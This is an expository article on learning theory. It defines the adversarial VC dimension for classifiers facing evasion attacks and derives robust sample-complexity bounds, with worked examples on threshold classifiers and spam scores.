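# The Adversarial VC Dimension and Robust Shattering

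## Learning from examples when test inputs can be altered

The adversarial VC dimension is a number defined for a class of classifiers and a kind of attack together. A classifier here is a rule that labels every input +1 or −1. When the dimension is small, a modest number of training examples is enough to find a classifier in the class that performs nearly as well under the attack as any other. The concept is based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced in 1971 and which serves the same purpose when there is no attacker. The attacker leaves the training examples unchanged and alters the inputs that the trained classifier has to label. Researchers call these evasion attacks, and they call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, is a different problem with its own theory.

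### The attacker

A spam filter might score each message by the share x of its words that appear on a list of suspicious words, and mark the message as spam (+1) when x is at least 0.5. A spammer can change the score by up to 0.1 by padding or rewording the message. The filter catches a spam message that scores 0.55, but misses it if padding lowers the score to 0.45. It still catches a spam message that scores 0.7, because the spammer can only lower that score to 0.6.

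The theory describes the attacker by a perturbation map U, which assigns to each input x the nonempty set U(x) of inputs that may replace it at test time. In the spam example, U(x) is the interval from x − 0.1 to x + 0.1. For images, such as the medical scans that Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) use as an illustration in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, U(x) usually contains every image that differs from x by at most some small amount ρ in each pixel. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, require only that U(x) be nonempty. It may be finite or infinite, need not be defined by a distance, and need not contain x.

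A classifier h has robust loss 1 on a labelled example (x, y) if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and robust loss 0 otherwise. Its robust risk is the expected robust loss on a fresh example from the same source as the training data:

R(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ].

With the cut-off at 0.5, the spam message that scores 0.55 has robust loss 1. A legitimate message that scores 0.45 also has robust loss 1, even though its sender doesn't want it blocked, because the definition takes the worst case for both labels.

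If U(x) = {x}, the attacker cannot alter x, and robust risk is the ordinary error rate. Larger sets U(x) can only raise the robust risk of each classifier, including the best one in the class. More data does not remove this increase. The adversarial VC dimension addresses the separate question of whether an attack also makes the best classifier harder to find from examples.

### What counts as learning

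The learner receives U, a hypothesis class H of classifiers, and m independent examples from an unknown distribution D. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning defines success. Given an error tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose robust risk is at most ε above the lowest robust risk in H. The same sample size m must suffice for every distribution D. The sample complexity is the smallest m for which some learner meets this requirement.

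This is the agnostic version of the task, which assumes nothing about how well H fits the data. In the realizable version, some classifier in H has zero robust risk, and the learner must get its own robust risk below ε. Realizability is a stronger assumption with an attacker than without one. For the spam filter, it requires spam and legitimate mail to be more than 0.2 apart in score, since otherwise the attacker can cause some message to be misclassified whatever the cut-off.

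A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote of several members. A majority vote can lie outside H even when H consists of intervals on a line, each labelling the points inside it +1. The majority vote of [0, 3], [0, 1] and [2, 3] labels +1 exactly the points in [0, 1] and [2, 3], and no single interval does that.

The most natural proper learner is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which picks the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. Without an attacker, it reduces to empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard method in the classical theory. RERM is also an idealised form of adversarial training, the usual way to make neural networks robust. Adversarial training uses gradient steps to search for a damaging alteration of each training input, then adjusts the network to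 label the altered input correctly, using a smooth loss instead of an error count. RERM assumes that the learner can always find the worst alteration of each input and the best classifier in H.

A network that makes few robust errors on its training data may still make many on new data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks in this way on two sets of images. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, robust accuracy on new images reached about 90 per cent, close to the training figure. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, the network fitted the training images even under attack, but it labelled only 47 per cent of new images correctly under attack. It labelled about 87 per cent of new images correctly when they were unaltered, so the failure was mainly in robustness. A theory of sample size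 has to explain when robust performance in training carries over to new data.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

In the classical theory, the answer depends on how many different labellings H can produce. A set of m inputs has 2^m possible labellings, and H shatters the set if its members produce all of them. VC(H) is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinity if H shatters arbitrarily large sets. To prove that VC(H) = d, one must show that H shatters at least one set of d points and no set of d + 1 points.

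Threshold classifiers on a line, which label +1 every point at or above a cut-off, have VC dimension 1. A cut-off can give a single point either label, but with two points a < b, no cut-off gives +1 to a and −1 to b. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) shows that intervals have VC dimension 2. An interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but with three points a < b < c, any interval that contains a and c also contains b.

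A halfspace classifier labels points +1 on one side of a hyperplane (a line in the plane, a plane in space) and −1 on the other. In d dimensions, the VC dimension of this class is d + 1. For the lower bound, take the origin and the d unit vectors, and give them any ±1 labels y₀, y₁, …, y_d. The function y₀/2 + y₁x₁ + … + y_d x_d has the sign of y₀ at the origin and the sign of y_i at the i-th unit vector, so its sign is a halfspace classifier that produces those labels. For the upper bound, any d + 2 points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect, by Radon's theorem, and no hyperplane can put such groups on opposite sides.

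The VC dimension is close to the number of parameters in these examples, but not in general. For example, the classifiers that label x by the sign of sin(θx) have infinite VC dimension even though θ is their only parameter.

What makes the VC dimension useful is a sharp change in the count of labellings once the number of points passes it. Let d now stand for the VC dimension of H. Sauer's lemma bounds the number of patterns that H produces on any m ≥ d points by

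C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. The growth is polynomial in m where one might have feared 2^m. On 20 points, intervals produce 211 patterns, exactly the sum on the left for d = 2, out of 1,048,576 conceivable ones.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves the slightly stronger result that the number of patterns H produces on a set of points is at most the number of subsets it shatters, including the empty subset. The proof is by induction on the number of points. Let c be one of the points, A the set of patterns that H produces on the other points, and B the set of patterns in A that H can extend to c with either label. The total number of patterns is |A| + |B|. By the induction hypothesis, |A| is at most the number of shattered subsets without c. Applying the hypothesis to the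 classifiers that produce B shows that |B| is at most the number of subsets of the other points that those classifiers shatter. H still shatters each of these subsets when c is added, because both labels are available at c, so |B| is at most the number of shattered subsets with c. Adding the two bounds completes the induction. Since no shattered subset has more than d points, the sum above follows. Norbert Sauer found the lemma in response to a problem of Erdős, Saharon Shelah and Micha Perles needed it in mathematical logic, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved it for statistics.

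### Why finite VC dimension decides ordinary learning

Without an attacker, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

To show that a finite dimension is enough, we compare each classifier's errors on the training sample with its errors on a second, imaginary sample of the same size m. For one fixed pattern of errors on the 2m points, the chance that the two halves differ in error rate by more than ρ falls exponentially in mρ². By Sauer's lemma there are at most (2em/d)^d patterns, and for large m the exponential decay outweighs this polynomial growth. So with high probability, every classifier in H has a training error close to its true error, a property called uniform convergence. If every gap is at most ε/2, the classifier with the lowest training error has a true error within ε of the best, so ERM succeeds.

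If H has infinite dimension, no learner, proper or improper, can learn it. For every m, H shatters some set of 2m points. Let D be uniform on that set, with labels chosen by fair coin tosses. Some member of H fits every possible labeling perfectly, but a learner with m examples has seen at most half of the points. On the rest, its predictions are wrong with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 1/4.

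The dimension also determines how many examples are needed. In the agnostic case, (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are necessary and sufficient, up to constant factors. In the realizable case, Blumer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier in H that fits the sample has error at most ε once m reaches the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). So 1,124 examples are enough to learn an interval to within 10 per cent error with 95 per cent confidence.

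The first half of this argument, which shows that ERM succeeds, depends only on which examples each hypothesis gets right or wrong. It works equally well for robust errors, provided that H produces few enough patterns of them. Without an attacker, each error pattern corresponds to exactly one labelling once the true labels are known, so counting one is the same as counting the other. With an attacker, this correspondence fails because the robust loss at x depends on the values of h throughout U(x). A class with a small VC dimension can therefore still produce a great many patterns of robust error. The adversarial VC dimension, AVC(H, U), is the VC dimension of the robust losses, so Sauer's lemma can use it to bound the number of these patterns.

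The second half does not carry over in the same way, because a large AVC(H, U) may cause RERM to fail without making the problem unlearnable. Montasser and colleagues give a class of VC dimension at most 1 and an attack under which no proper learner can robustly learn it. They also prove that improper learners can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension.

### Where the question came from

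Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, studied an attacker who has at most k known ways to corrupt each input. Their example is a firm that decides on bonuses from records of its employees' work, which a manager might inflate or understate. They modeled this as a zero-sum game in which the learner picks a mixture of classifiers and the adversary picks corruptions. Their algorithm simulates the game on the clean sample. In each round, it runs an ordinary ERM routine on the corrupted versions of the training inputs, then gives more weight to the corruptions that the resulting classifier misclassified. For a finite class H, they showed that about (1/ε⁴) log(|H|/δ) examples are enough for performance on the sample to carry over to new inputs.

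A bound that grows with log |H| is vacuous for an infinite class, even one as simple as thresholds on a line. *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning* (Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour, 2018) removed this restriction by using VC(H). But its bound still grew with k, the number of choices the attacker has for each input, and an attacker who may shift every coordinate by any amount up to ρ has infinitely many.

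Schmidt and colleagues studied particular distributions and found one, a mixture of two Gaussians, on which robust learning takes far more data than ordinary learning. In the distribution-free setting, learning halfspaces in d dimensions takes a number of examples proportional to d when there is no attacker. Schmidt and colleagues ended by asking whether that number is still enough when an attacker can alter the test inputs. They knew of no work on this question.

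Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) defined the adversarial VC dimension in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* and proved that RERM can learn under every distribution when this dimension is finite. They showed that for halfspaces in ℝ^d under the usual norm-bounded attacks, it equals d + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. For other classes and attacks, it can be far larger or far smaller than the ordinary dimension, so it can't be inferred from VC(H) alone.

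Eight years later, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that a learner that votes over many RERM classifiers needs only about as many examples as VC(H) requires, whatever the attack. The adversarial VC dimension matters for a learner that runs RERM once and keeps the resulting classifier, the procedure that adversarial training approximates. Analyzing such a learner for a given H and U means finding or at least bounding AVC(H, U), and working out how many examples suffice for that value.

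## How to write down the robust loss and test whether it shatters a set

To find AVC(H, U), we first decide what the correct label is for an altered input. We then replace each classifier in H with a version that accounts for the attack and write down the errors this version makes on labelled examples. AVC(H, U) is the size of the largest set of examples on which every pattern of errors occurs.

### The right answer for an altered input

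The robust loss keeps the original label, so a spam message still counts as spam after the spammer pads it. The alternative is to compare the classifier with the truth at the altered input, which assumes that a true concept c correctly labels every possible input. The original-label rule counts an error at x if h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x), while the alternative counts one if h(z) ≠ c(z) for some such z. Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, calls these "constant-in-the-ball" and "exact-in-the-ball" robustness, respectively. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, call the corresponding risks "corrupted-input" and "error-region" risk, respectively.

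The two rules agree whenever no permitted alteration changes the true label. Diochnos and colleagues expect this to hold for images and voice recordings, where small alterations usually don't change a person's judgement. Gourdeau is less sure about handwritten digits, since a 3 can easily become an 8.

When an attack can change the true label, an error under one rule may not be an error under the other. Suppose the true cut-off for spam is a score of 0.5, the attacker can move a score by up to 0.1, and a message scores 0.55. A filter with its cut-off at 0.5 always matches the true label, so it makes no exact-in-the-ball error. But it labels a score of 0.45 as legitimate, which is an error under the original-label rule. A filter with its cut-off at 0.3 labels every score from 0.45 to 0.65 as spam, so it makes no error under the original-label rule. But it makes an exact-in-the-ball error because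 the true label at 0.45 is legitimate.

The original-label rule can therefore penalise the true concept. Gourdeau gives the example of a parity function, which labels a string of bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. An attacker who can flip one bit can always change the function's output, so the true concept has robust risk 1. On uniformly random strings, a classifier that gives every string the same label has robust risk only 1/2.

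The original-label rule lets a learner compute the loss of h from U and the training example (x, y) alone. The exact-in-the-ball rule requires knowing c throughout U(x), but the training data give c only at x. The original-label rule also makes sense when labels are noisy and no true concept exists. The definition of the adversarial VC dimension uses this rule, which Montasser and Hanneke and Shaeiri also use in their 2026 papers.

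### The corrupted classifier

Cullina and colleagues build the attack into each classifier h by defining a corrupted classifier κ(h), which has three possible outputs:

- κ(h)(x) = +1 if h(z) = +1 for every z in U(x);
- κ(h)(x) = −1 if h(z) = −1 for every z in U(x);
- κ(h)(x) = ⊥ if h takes both values on U(x).

The symbol ⊥ means "always wrong", because when h takes both values on U(x), the attacker can pick an alteration that h mislabels, whatever the true label is. For the spam filter with its cut-off at 0.5, the corrupted classifier outputs −1 for scores below 0.4, +1 for scores of at least 0.6, and ⊥ in between.

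Qi and Wilder (2019), in *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, give a shorter form that works for any number of labels. The corrupted classifier outputs h(x) if h is constant on U(x), and ⊥ otherwise. This assumes that U(x) contains x. If the attacker has to change the input, the corrupted classifier should instead output the common value of h on U(x), which may differ from h(x). For numerical outputs, Qi and Wilder allow a tolerance, so the corrupted classifier still outputs h(x) as long as no alteration of x moves the output too far from h(x).

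### The robust loss class

The robust loss of h equals the ordinary loss of the corrupted classifier κ(h) at every labelled example (x, y). This is because the robust loss of h is 0 exactly when h(z) = y for every z in U(x), which is exactly when κ(h)(x) = y.

The robust loss class contains one such loss function for each classifier in H:

L(H, U) = { (x, y) ↦ 1[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ] : h in H },

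where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. On m labelled examples, each classifier produces a string of m zeros and ones, its error pattern. AVC(H, U) is the largest m for which some set of m labelled examples receives all 2^m patterns, or infinity if there is no largest m.

Cullina and colleagues defined the adversarial VC dimension in 2018 using corrupted classifiers. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues defined it directly as the VC dimension of the robust loss class. The two losses agree on every labelled example, so they produce the same patterns and both definitions give the same number.

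Both definitions count patterns of errors, because the usual definition of shattering applies only to classifiers with two outputs and κ(h) has three. Each pattern requires a different classifier, so a finite class has AVC(H, U) ≤ log₂|H|. Classifiers with the same corrupted version κ(h) count only once.

For a learner that picks from H, learning with an attacker is thus equivalent to learning the corrupted classifiers without an attacker. The equivalence is weaker for improper learners, which cannot choose an arbitrary three-valued function. For instance, if U(x) and U(x′) share a point, no classifier has a corrupted version that outputs +1 at x and −1 at x′. Montasser and colleagues treat robust learning as a case of Vapnik's "General Learning", in which the learner minimises the expected value of a loss drawn from an arbitrary family. They point out that robust learning is not, in general,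 ordinary supervised learning with a modified class or loss.

### Why the labels matter

Without an attacker, error patterns correspond one to one with labellings, so we can ignore the labels when looking for a shattered set. Changing the label of one example only swaps 0 and 1 at its position in every pattern.

The output ⊥ breaks this symmetry because it is an error under both labels. Cullina and colleagues use a class of point functions that shows this on the integers. Let h_a label the integer a as +1 and every other integer as −1, and let the attacker move an input by at most one step. Every U(x) contains three integers, so no corrupted classifier outputs +1. The corrupted h_a outputs ⊥ if x is within one step of a, and −1 otherwise.

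If the inputs 0 and 1 both have the label −1, all four error patterns occur: a = 0 gives two errors, a = −1 gives an error only at 0, a = 2 gives an error only at 1, and a = 5 gives none. If both have the label +1, every classifier errs on both, so only one pattern occurs. If the labels differ, two patterns occur.

Montasser and colleagues construct a class and m inputs for which changing the labels makes the largest possible difference to the number of loss patterns. When every label is +1, the inputs produce all 2^m patterns. When every label is −1, they produce only one, because every classifier in the class labels the unaltered inputs +1 and so errs on all of them.

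To test whether m inputs can form a shattered set, we may therefore have to try all 2^m ways of labelling them. If H contains the negation of each of its classifiers, we need to try only half of them. The robust loss of −h at (x, −y) equals that of h at (x, y), so reversing all the labels leaves the set of loss patterns unchanged.

The symmetry returns if we fix the altered inputs before choosing the classifier, as Hanneke and Shaeiri do in their proof. They pick one altered input z_i for each example and record only whether h(z_i) ≠ y_i. Changing a label then only swaps the zeros and ones in that position, so the ordinary VC dimension bounds the number of patterns. In the robust loss, however, the alteration that causes an error can differ for each h.

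### Error regions

We can also picture robust errors as regions of the input space. For a label y, either +1 or −1, the error region of h is the set of all x for which U(x) contains a point that h labels −y. If U(x) consists of all points within distance r of x, the error region contains every point that h labels −y and every point within distance r of one.

Without an attacker, the two error regions are complementary. With an attacker, they still cover the whole space, since U(x) is never empty, but they overlap wherever κ(h) outputs ⊥. To produce a given error pattern, h has to satisfy one condition for each example:

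| True label of x | Required robust loss | What h must do on U(x) | Output of κ(h) at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | label every point +1 | +1 |
| +1 | 1 | label at least one point −1 | −1 or ⊥ |
| −1 | 0 | label every point −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | label at least one point +1 | +1 or ⊥ |

A classifier h is correct on an example only if it gives the right label at every point of U(x), which rules out many candidate sets before any detailed calculation. Some classifier must make no errors on a shattered set, so two examples with opposite labels must have disjoint perturbation sets. If the attacker can move a point in ordinary space by up to r, such examples must be more than 2r apart. Examples with the same label may have overlapping perturbation sets, as the inputs 0 and 1 do in the point-function example. A shattered set also can't contain an example that no classifier in the class labels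 correctly throughout U(x). In the point-function class this excludes every positive example, so shattered sets there contain only negative examples.

### Thresholds on a line

Threshold classifiers are simple enough to work out in full. Let h_t label x as +1 if x ≥ t and as −1 otherwise, and let U(x) = [x − r, x + r]. The attacker does best to lower a positive example to x − r and to raise a negative example to x + r. So

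- h_t errs on (x, +1) exactly when t > x − r;
- h_t errs on (x, −1) exactly when t ≤ x + r.

A single positive example x is shattered, because the cut-off t = x − r classifies it correctly and any higher cut-off classifies it incorrectly. The dimension is therefore at least 1. To show that it is exactly 1, we check that no pair of examples produces all four patterns of correct and incorrect classification.

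If a < b are both positive examples and h_t errs on b, then t > b − r > a − r, so h_t also errs on a. No cut-off therefore gets a right and b wrong. If both are negative and h_t errs on a, then t ≤ a + r < b + r, so h_t also errs on b, and no cut-off gets a wrong and b right.

A positive example p and a negative example q are both wrong only if p − r < t ≤ q + r, which requires p − q < 2r. They are both right only if q + r < t ≤ p − r, which requires p − q > 2r. These conditions on p − q contradict each other, so at least one of the two patterns never occurs.

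In the spam example, where r = 0.1, suppose a spam message scores 0.55 and a legitimate one 0.45. A cut-off of 0.5 gets both wrong, and no cut-off gets both right. If the spam message scores 0.7 instead, a cut-off of 0.58 gets both right, and no cut-off gets both wrong.

No pair is shattered, so no larger set is either. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore 1 for every r ≥ 0, the same as the ordinary VC dimension of thresholds.

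The attacker's best move is the same against every threshold, so the dimension does not rise. A robust error on x is an ordinary error on x − r or x + r, depending on the label. The same reasoning applies to any class in which each labelled example has a single worst alteration, meaning one that every h in H mislabels whenever it mislabels any point of U(x). If the robust loss class then shatters a set of examples, H must shatter their worst alterations, so AVC(H, U) ≤ VC(H). Halfspaces in two or more dimensions need a different argument, because the worst direction to move a point depends on how the boundary is tilted.

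### The loss class under the exact-in-the-ball rule

If the true concept judges the altered input, the loss no longer depends on a separate label y. It depends on the pair of functions c and h:

ℓ(c, h)(x) = 1 if c(z) ≠ h(z) for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

The error region is now the set where c and h disagree, enlarged by the attack. Gourdeau takes the VC dimension of the class of all these loss functions and calls it analogous to the adversarial VC dimension. In this class, c ranges over the possible true concepts and h ranges over H.

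The two dimensions can differ even for thresholds. Suppose one of c and h has cut-off s and the other has a larger cut-off t. They disagree on scores in [s, t), so the error region is [s − r, t + r). If the cut-offs are equal, the error region is empty. These regions shatter any two points but no three, so their dimension is 2 for every r, including r = 0.

If c is fixed, a radius of zero recovers the ordinary VC dimension, as Gourdeau remarks, because the losses are the classifiers in H with some of their outputs flipped. For thresholds, this dimension is 1. The remark does not hold in general if c also varies. Gourdeau's sample bound needs only the class with c fixed, so using the dimension over all pairs gives a valid bound that may be larger than necessary.

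A finite dimension is also less useful here, because the learner cannot tell from the training examples whether h agrees with c on the rest of U(x). Gourdeau therefore applies the bound to learners that can query an oracle. Given a training input x and a candidate h, the oracle either confirms that h agrees with c throughout U(x) or returns a point where they disagree.

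## How to turn the dimension into a sample size

From here on, D stands for AVC(H, U). When D is finite, a formula in D, ε and δ gives a number of training examples that is always enough for RERM. The formula grows with D, so any upper bound on D can replace it when the exact value is hard to find. The number of examples needed grows like 1/ε² in the agnostic setting, but only about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, in the realizable setting.

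### The agnostic bound

Let R̂(h) be the fraction of the m training examples on which h makes a robust error. RERM returns the classifier ĥ with the smallest R̂. Since R(h) is the ordinary risk of the corrupted classifier κ(h), RERM is equivalent to running ERM over the corrupted classifiers with no attacker. Cullina and colleagues use this equivalence to apply a standard proof to the robust setting.

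Let h* be the best classifier in H. Because R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h*),

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ [R(ĥ) − R̂(ĥ)] + [R̂(h*) − R(h*)].

The second bracket has mean zero, since h* does not depend on the sample. The first is harder to bound, because RERM chose ĥ to do well on this sample. We bound it by G, the largest value of R(h) − R̂(h) over all h in H. Changing one training example moves the sum of G and the second bracket by at most 2/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its mean, then implies that the sum exceeds its mean, which equals the mean of G, by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/m) with probability at most δ.

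Symmetrisation removes the unknown distribution from G. Imagine a second sample of m examples. R(h) is the expected error rate of h on it, so the mean of G is at most the mean of the largest difference between a classifier's error rates on the two samples. Both samples come from the same source, so swapping the i-th example of one with the i-th example of the other changes nothing on average. We can toss a fair coin for each i to decide whether to swap, which multiplies the i-th difference by a random sign s_i = ±1. Splitting the sum into one part for each sample shows that the mean of G is at most twice the expected value of

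Rad = E[ max over h in H of (s₁ℓ₁(h) + … + s_mℓ_m(h))/m ],

where ℓ_i(h) is the robust loss of h on the i-th training example and E averages over the signs. This quantity is the Rademacher complexity of the error patterns. It measures how closely some pattern of robust errors can match random noise. It is 0 if H produces a single pattern and 1/2 if H produces all 2^m. For the point functions on the integers, with an attacker who moves inputs by one step, the inputs 0 and 1 have Rademacher complexity 1/2 if both labels are −1, 1/4 if the labels differ, and 0 if both are +1.

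Massart's lemma bounds Rad in terms of the number N of patterns. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves Rad unchanged, because the signs average to zero, and it turns each pattern into a string of values ±1/2. For one pattern, let X be the sum of these values, each multiplied by its random sign. For any λ > 0, the mean of e^(λX) is at most e^(λ²m/8). The largest of the N sums therefore has a mean of at most (ln N)/λ + λm/8. Choosing λ = √(8 ln N/m) and dividing by m gives

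Rad ≤ √(ln N/(2m)).

The robust loss class consists of 0/1 functions and has VC dimension D, so Sauer's lemma gives N ≤ (em/D)^D once m ≥ D. Putting the steps together, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) − R(h*) ≤ √(2D ln(em/D)/m) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/m).

With D = 11 and 50,000 examples, for instance, RERM comes within 0.078 of the best robust risk in H with probability at least 99 per cent.

Solving for m leads to the theorem that Cullina and colleagues proved in 2018. For some universal constant C, the number of examples that RERM needs satisfies

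m ≤ C (D log(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

The form of Sauer's lemma used above improves log(D/ε) to log(1/ε). A technique called chaining removes this logarithm too, as Cullina and colleagues point out in a footnote. Massart's lemma does not take into account that many of the N patterns differ on only a few examples. Chaining approximates each pattern by a series of successively finer ones, and the amount each refinement adds to the bound depends on how much it changes the pattern. This gives a Rademacher complexity of order √(D/m), and hence a sample size of order (D + log(1/δ))/ε². *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states the bound in this form for any loss that takes only the values 0 and 1.

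One can also stop the proof before Massart's lemma and bound Rad directly. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) does this for relaxed versions of the robust loss, because the VC dimension of the resulting loss classes can be arbitrarily larger than VC(H).

### The realizable bound

If some classifier in H has zero robust risk, RERM always finds a classifier with no robust errors on the sample. We then only have to rule out classifiers that have high robust risk but happen to make no robust errors on the sample. A single robust error rules out a classifier, and a classifier with robust risk ε makes about one every 1/ε examples, so the sample size bound has 1/ε in place of 1/ε².

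For each h, let E_h be the set of labelled examples on which h makes a robust error, which has probability R(h). A finite set of labelled examples is an ε-net if it contains a member of every E_h whose probability exceeds ε. If the training sample is an ε-net, every classifier with robust risk above ε makes a robust error on at least one training example, and RERM cannot return such a classifier.

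Blumer and colleagues bound the probability that a random sample fails to be an ε-net, which they call an "ε-transversal". Suppose the sample misses some E_h of probability above ε. If we then draw a second sample of m examples, with m ≥ 2/ε, at least εm/2 of them fall in that E_h with probability at least 1/2. So the probability of failure is at most twice the probability that the first sample misses some E_h that the second hits at least εm/2 times.

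Now fix all 2m examples and shuffle them. If k of them lie in E_h, the chance that all k land in the second half is at most 2^(−k), which is at most 2^(−εm/2) when k ≥ εm/2. By Sauer's lemma, the sets E_h pick out at most (2em/D)^D different subsets of the 2m examples. Adding up the chances gives

P[the sample is not an ε-net] ≤ 2 (2em/D)^D 2^(−εm/2).

The exponential factor wins once m is of order (D log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (2017) gives the classical learning bound in this form and remarks that it basically says a random sample is an ε-net with high probability. The explicit sample size that Blumer and colleagues give for ordinary learning also carries over, with D in place of VC(H). It is enough for m to reach the larger of

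(4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8D/ε) log₂(13/ε).

The theorem is about a class of sets of inputs and a target set that the learner tries to match. To apply it here, we take labelled examples as the inputs, the sets E_h as the class, and the empty set as the target. A classifier then matches the target on the sample exactly when it makes no robust errors there. The version of the theorem in the paper's appendix does not require the target to belong to the class, so the guarantee doesn't depend on realizability. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H that makes no robust errors on the sample has robust risk at most ε.

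Both bounds require the sets and events in their proofs to have well-defined probabilities. Blumer and colleagues show why this matters. Assuming the continuum hypothesis, they order the points of [0, 1] so that only countably many come before any given point. Their class consists of the empty set and, for each point, the set of that point and all later ones. It has VC dimension 1, but for any finite sample, it contains a set that misses the whole sample and has probability 1. If the target is the empty set, a learner can therefore fit every sample perfectly and still be wrong on a new point with probability 1. An arbitrary perturbation map can make the robust losses non-measurable even when every classifier in H is measurable, so Montasser and colleagues explicitly assume that these losses are measurable.

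### Sample sizes in numbers

Take ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, so that RERM must come within 5 percentage points of its target with probability 99 per cent. For D = 11, the dimension of halfspaces in ten-dimensional space under the usual norm-bounded attacks, the two terms of the realizable formula are

(4/0.05) log₂(200) ≈ 612 and (8 × 11/0.05) log₂(260) ≈ 14,119.

The larger one counts, so about 14,100 examples are enough. The agnostic column below comes from the inequality with explicit constants, before chaining.

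| D | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,300 | 102,000 |
| 11 | 14,100 | 132,000 |
| 116 | 149,000 | 1,060,000 |

These are worst-case guarantees for RERM, so a particular problem may need fewer examples. They hold for every distribution and for any way of breaking ties among the classifiers with the fewest training errors.

The formulas are also loose. In the realizable case with D = 11, the same 14,100 examples would be enough even for δ = 10^(−50). Solving the ε-net inequality numerically lowers the requirement to about 5,300 examples. Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs (1993), in *Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, improved the classical bounds by a factor of about 4 log₂ e, or 5.8, which would bring the requirement below 3,000.

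The realizable formula can also give a probable lower bound on D when a network generalizes poorly. For any class with D up to 664, 50,000 examples are enough to guarantee, with 99 per cent probability, that a network with no robust training errors has a robust error of at most 50 per cent on new images (ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01). Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and it had a robust error of 53 per cent on new images. If it made no robust errors on the training images, its class very probably has an adversarial VC dimension above 664. The evidence is not conclusive, because a gradient-based attack can miss some training errors.

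### The best classifier may still be poor

Both bounds cover only the gap in robust risk between RERM's classifier and the best classifier in H. The best classifier's robust risk can also rise as the attacker gets stronger.

Threshold classifiers have adversarial VC dimension 1 for every attack radius r. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a message is spam exactly when its score is at least 0.5. Without an attacker, the cut-off 0.5 makes no errors. If the attacker can move scores by r, that cut-off fails on every message within r of it, and no other cut-off does better for r up to 0.25. So the lowest robust risk is 0.2 for r = 0.1 and 0.5 for r = 0.25. In both cases, about 24,000 examples guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, but for r = 0.25 the guarantee is useless, because a filter that lets everything through also has robust risk 0.5.

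Training against a strong attacker also gives some protection against a weaker one. Any classifier's robust risk under the weaker attack is at most its robust risk under the stronger one, so the upper bound also applies to the weaker attack. However, the classifier may be far from the best available against the weaker attack.

### A finite dimension is sufficient but not necessary

Learning may still be possible when D is infinite, whereas an infinite VC dimension rules it out when there is no attacker. Montasser and colleagues trace this difference to Vapnik's "General Learning" setting, where a learner can succeed even if training losses do not converge uniformly to true losses over the class.

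The point functions show how this can happen. Under the one-step attack, each of them errs on every positive example. The classifier that labels everything −1 also errs on every positive example but never on a negative one, so it is at least as good as every point function under every distribution. A learner can output it without seeing any data. Cullina and colleagues define the same class on a d-dimensional grid, where D is at least d, and the learner still needs no examples to output this classifier.

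RERM can do badly on the same problem. Suppose d shattered examples are all negative and equally likely, and RERM gets at most d/2 training examples. Because the set is shattered, the class contains a classifier that is right on every training example and wrong on all the others. RERM may return this classifier, whose robust risk is at least 1/2. Here a large D indicates that RERM may fail, but it does not show that learning is hard.

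*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* pairs its upper bound with a lower bound of the same order on the number of examples needed to estimate the lowest risk in H. The lower bound is correct for ordinary classification but not for every loss class, and point functions on the grid are a counterexample. Their lowest robust risk is the probability of a positive label, which takes about log(1/δ)/ε² examples to estimate, however large D is.

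Lower bounds that hold for all learners need a different notion of shattering. For learners that may take votes, the 2026 results of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri replace D with VC(H).

### Does robust learning need more data?

For halfspaces in d dimensions, D equals the ordinary VC dimension, so the bounds are the same with and without an attacker. This seems to conflict with a result by Schmidt and colleagues that, for a Gaussian mixture, any algorithm needs much more data when there is an attacker.

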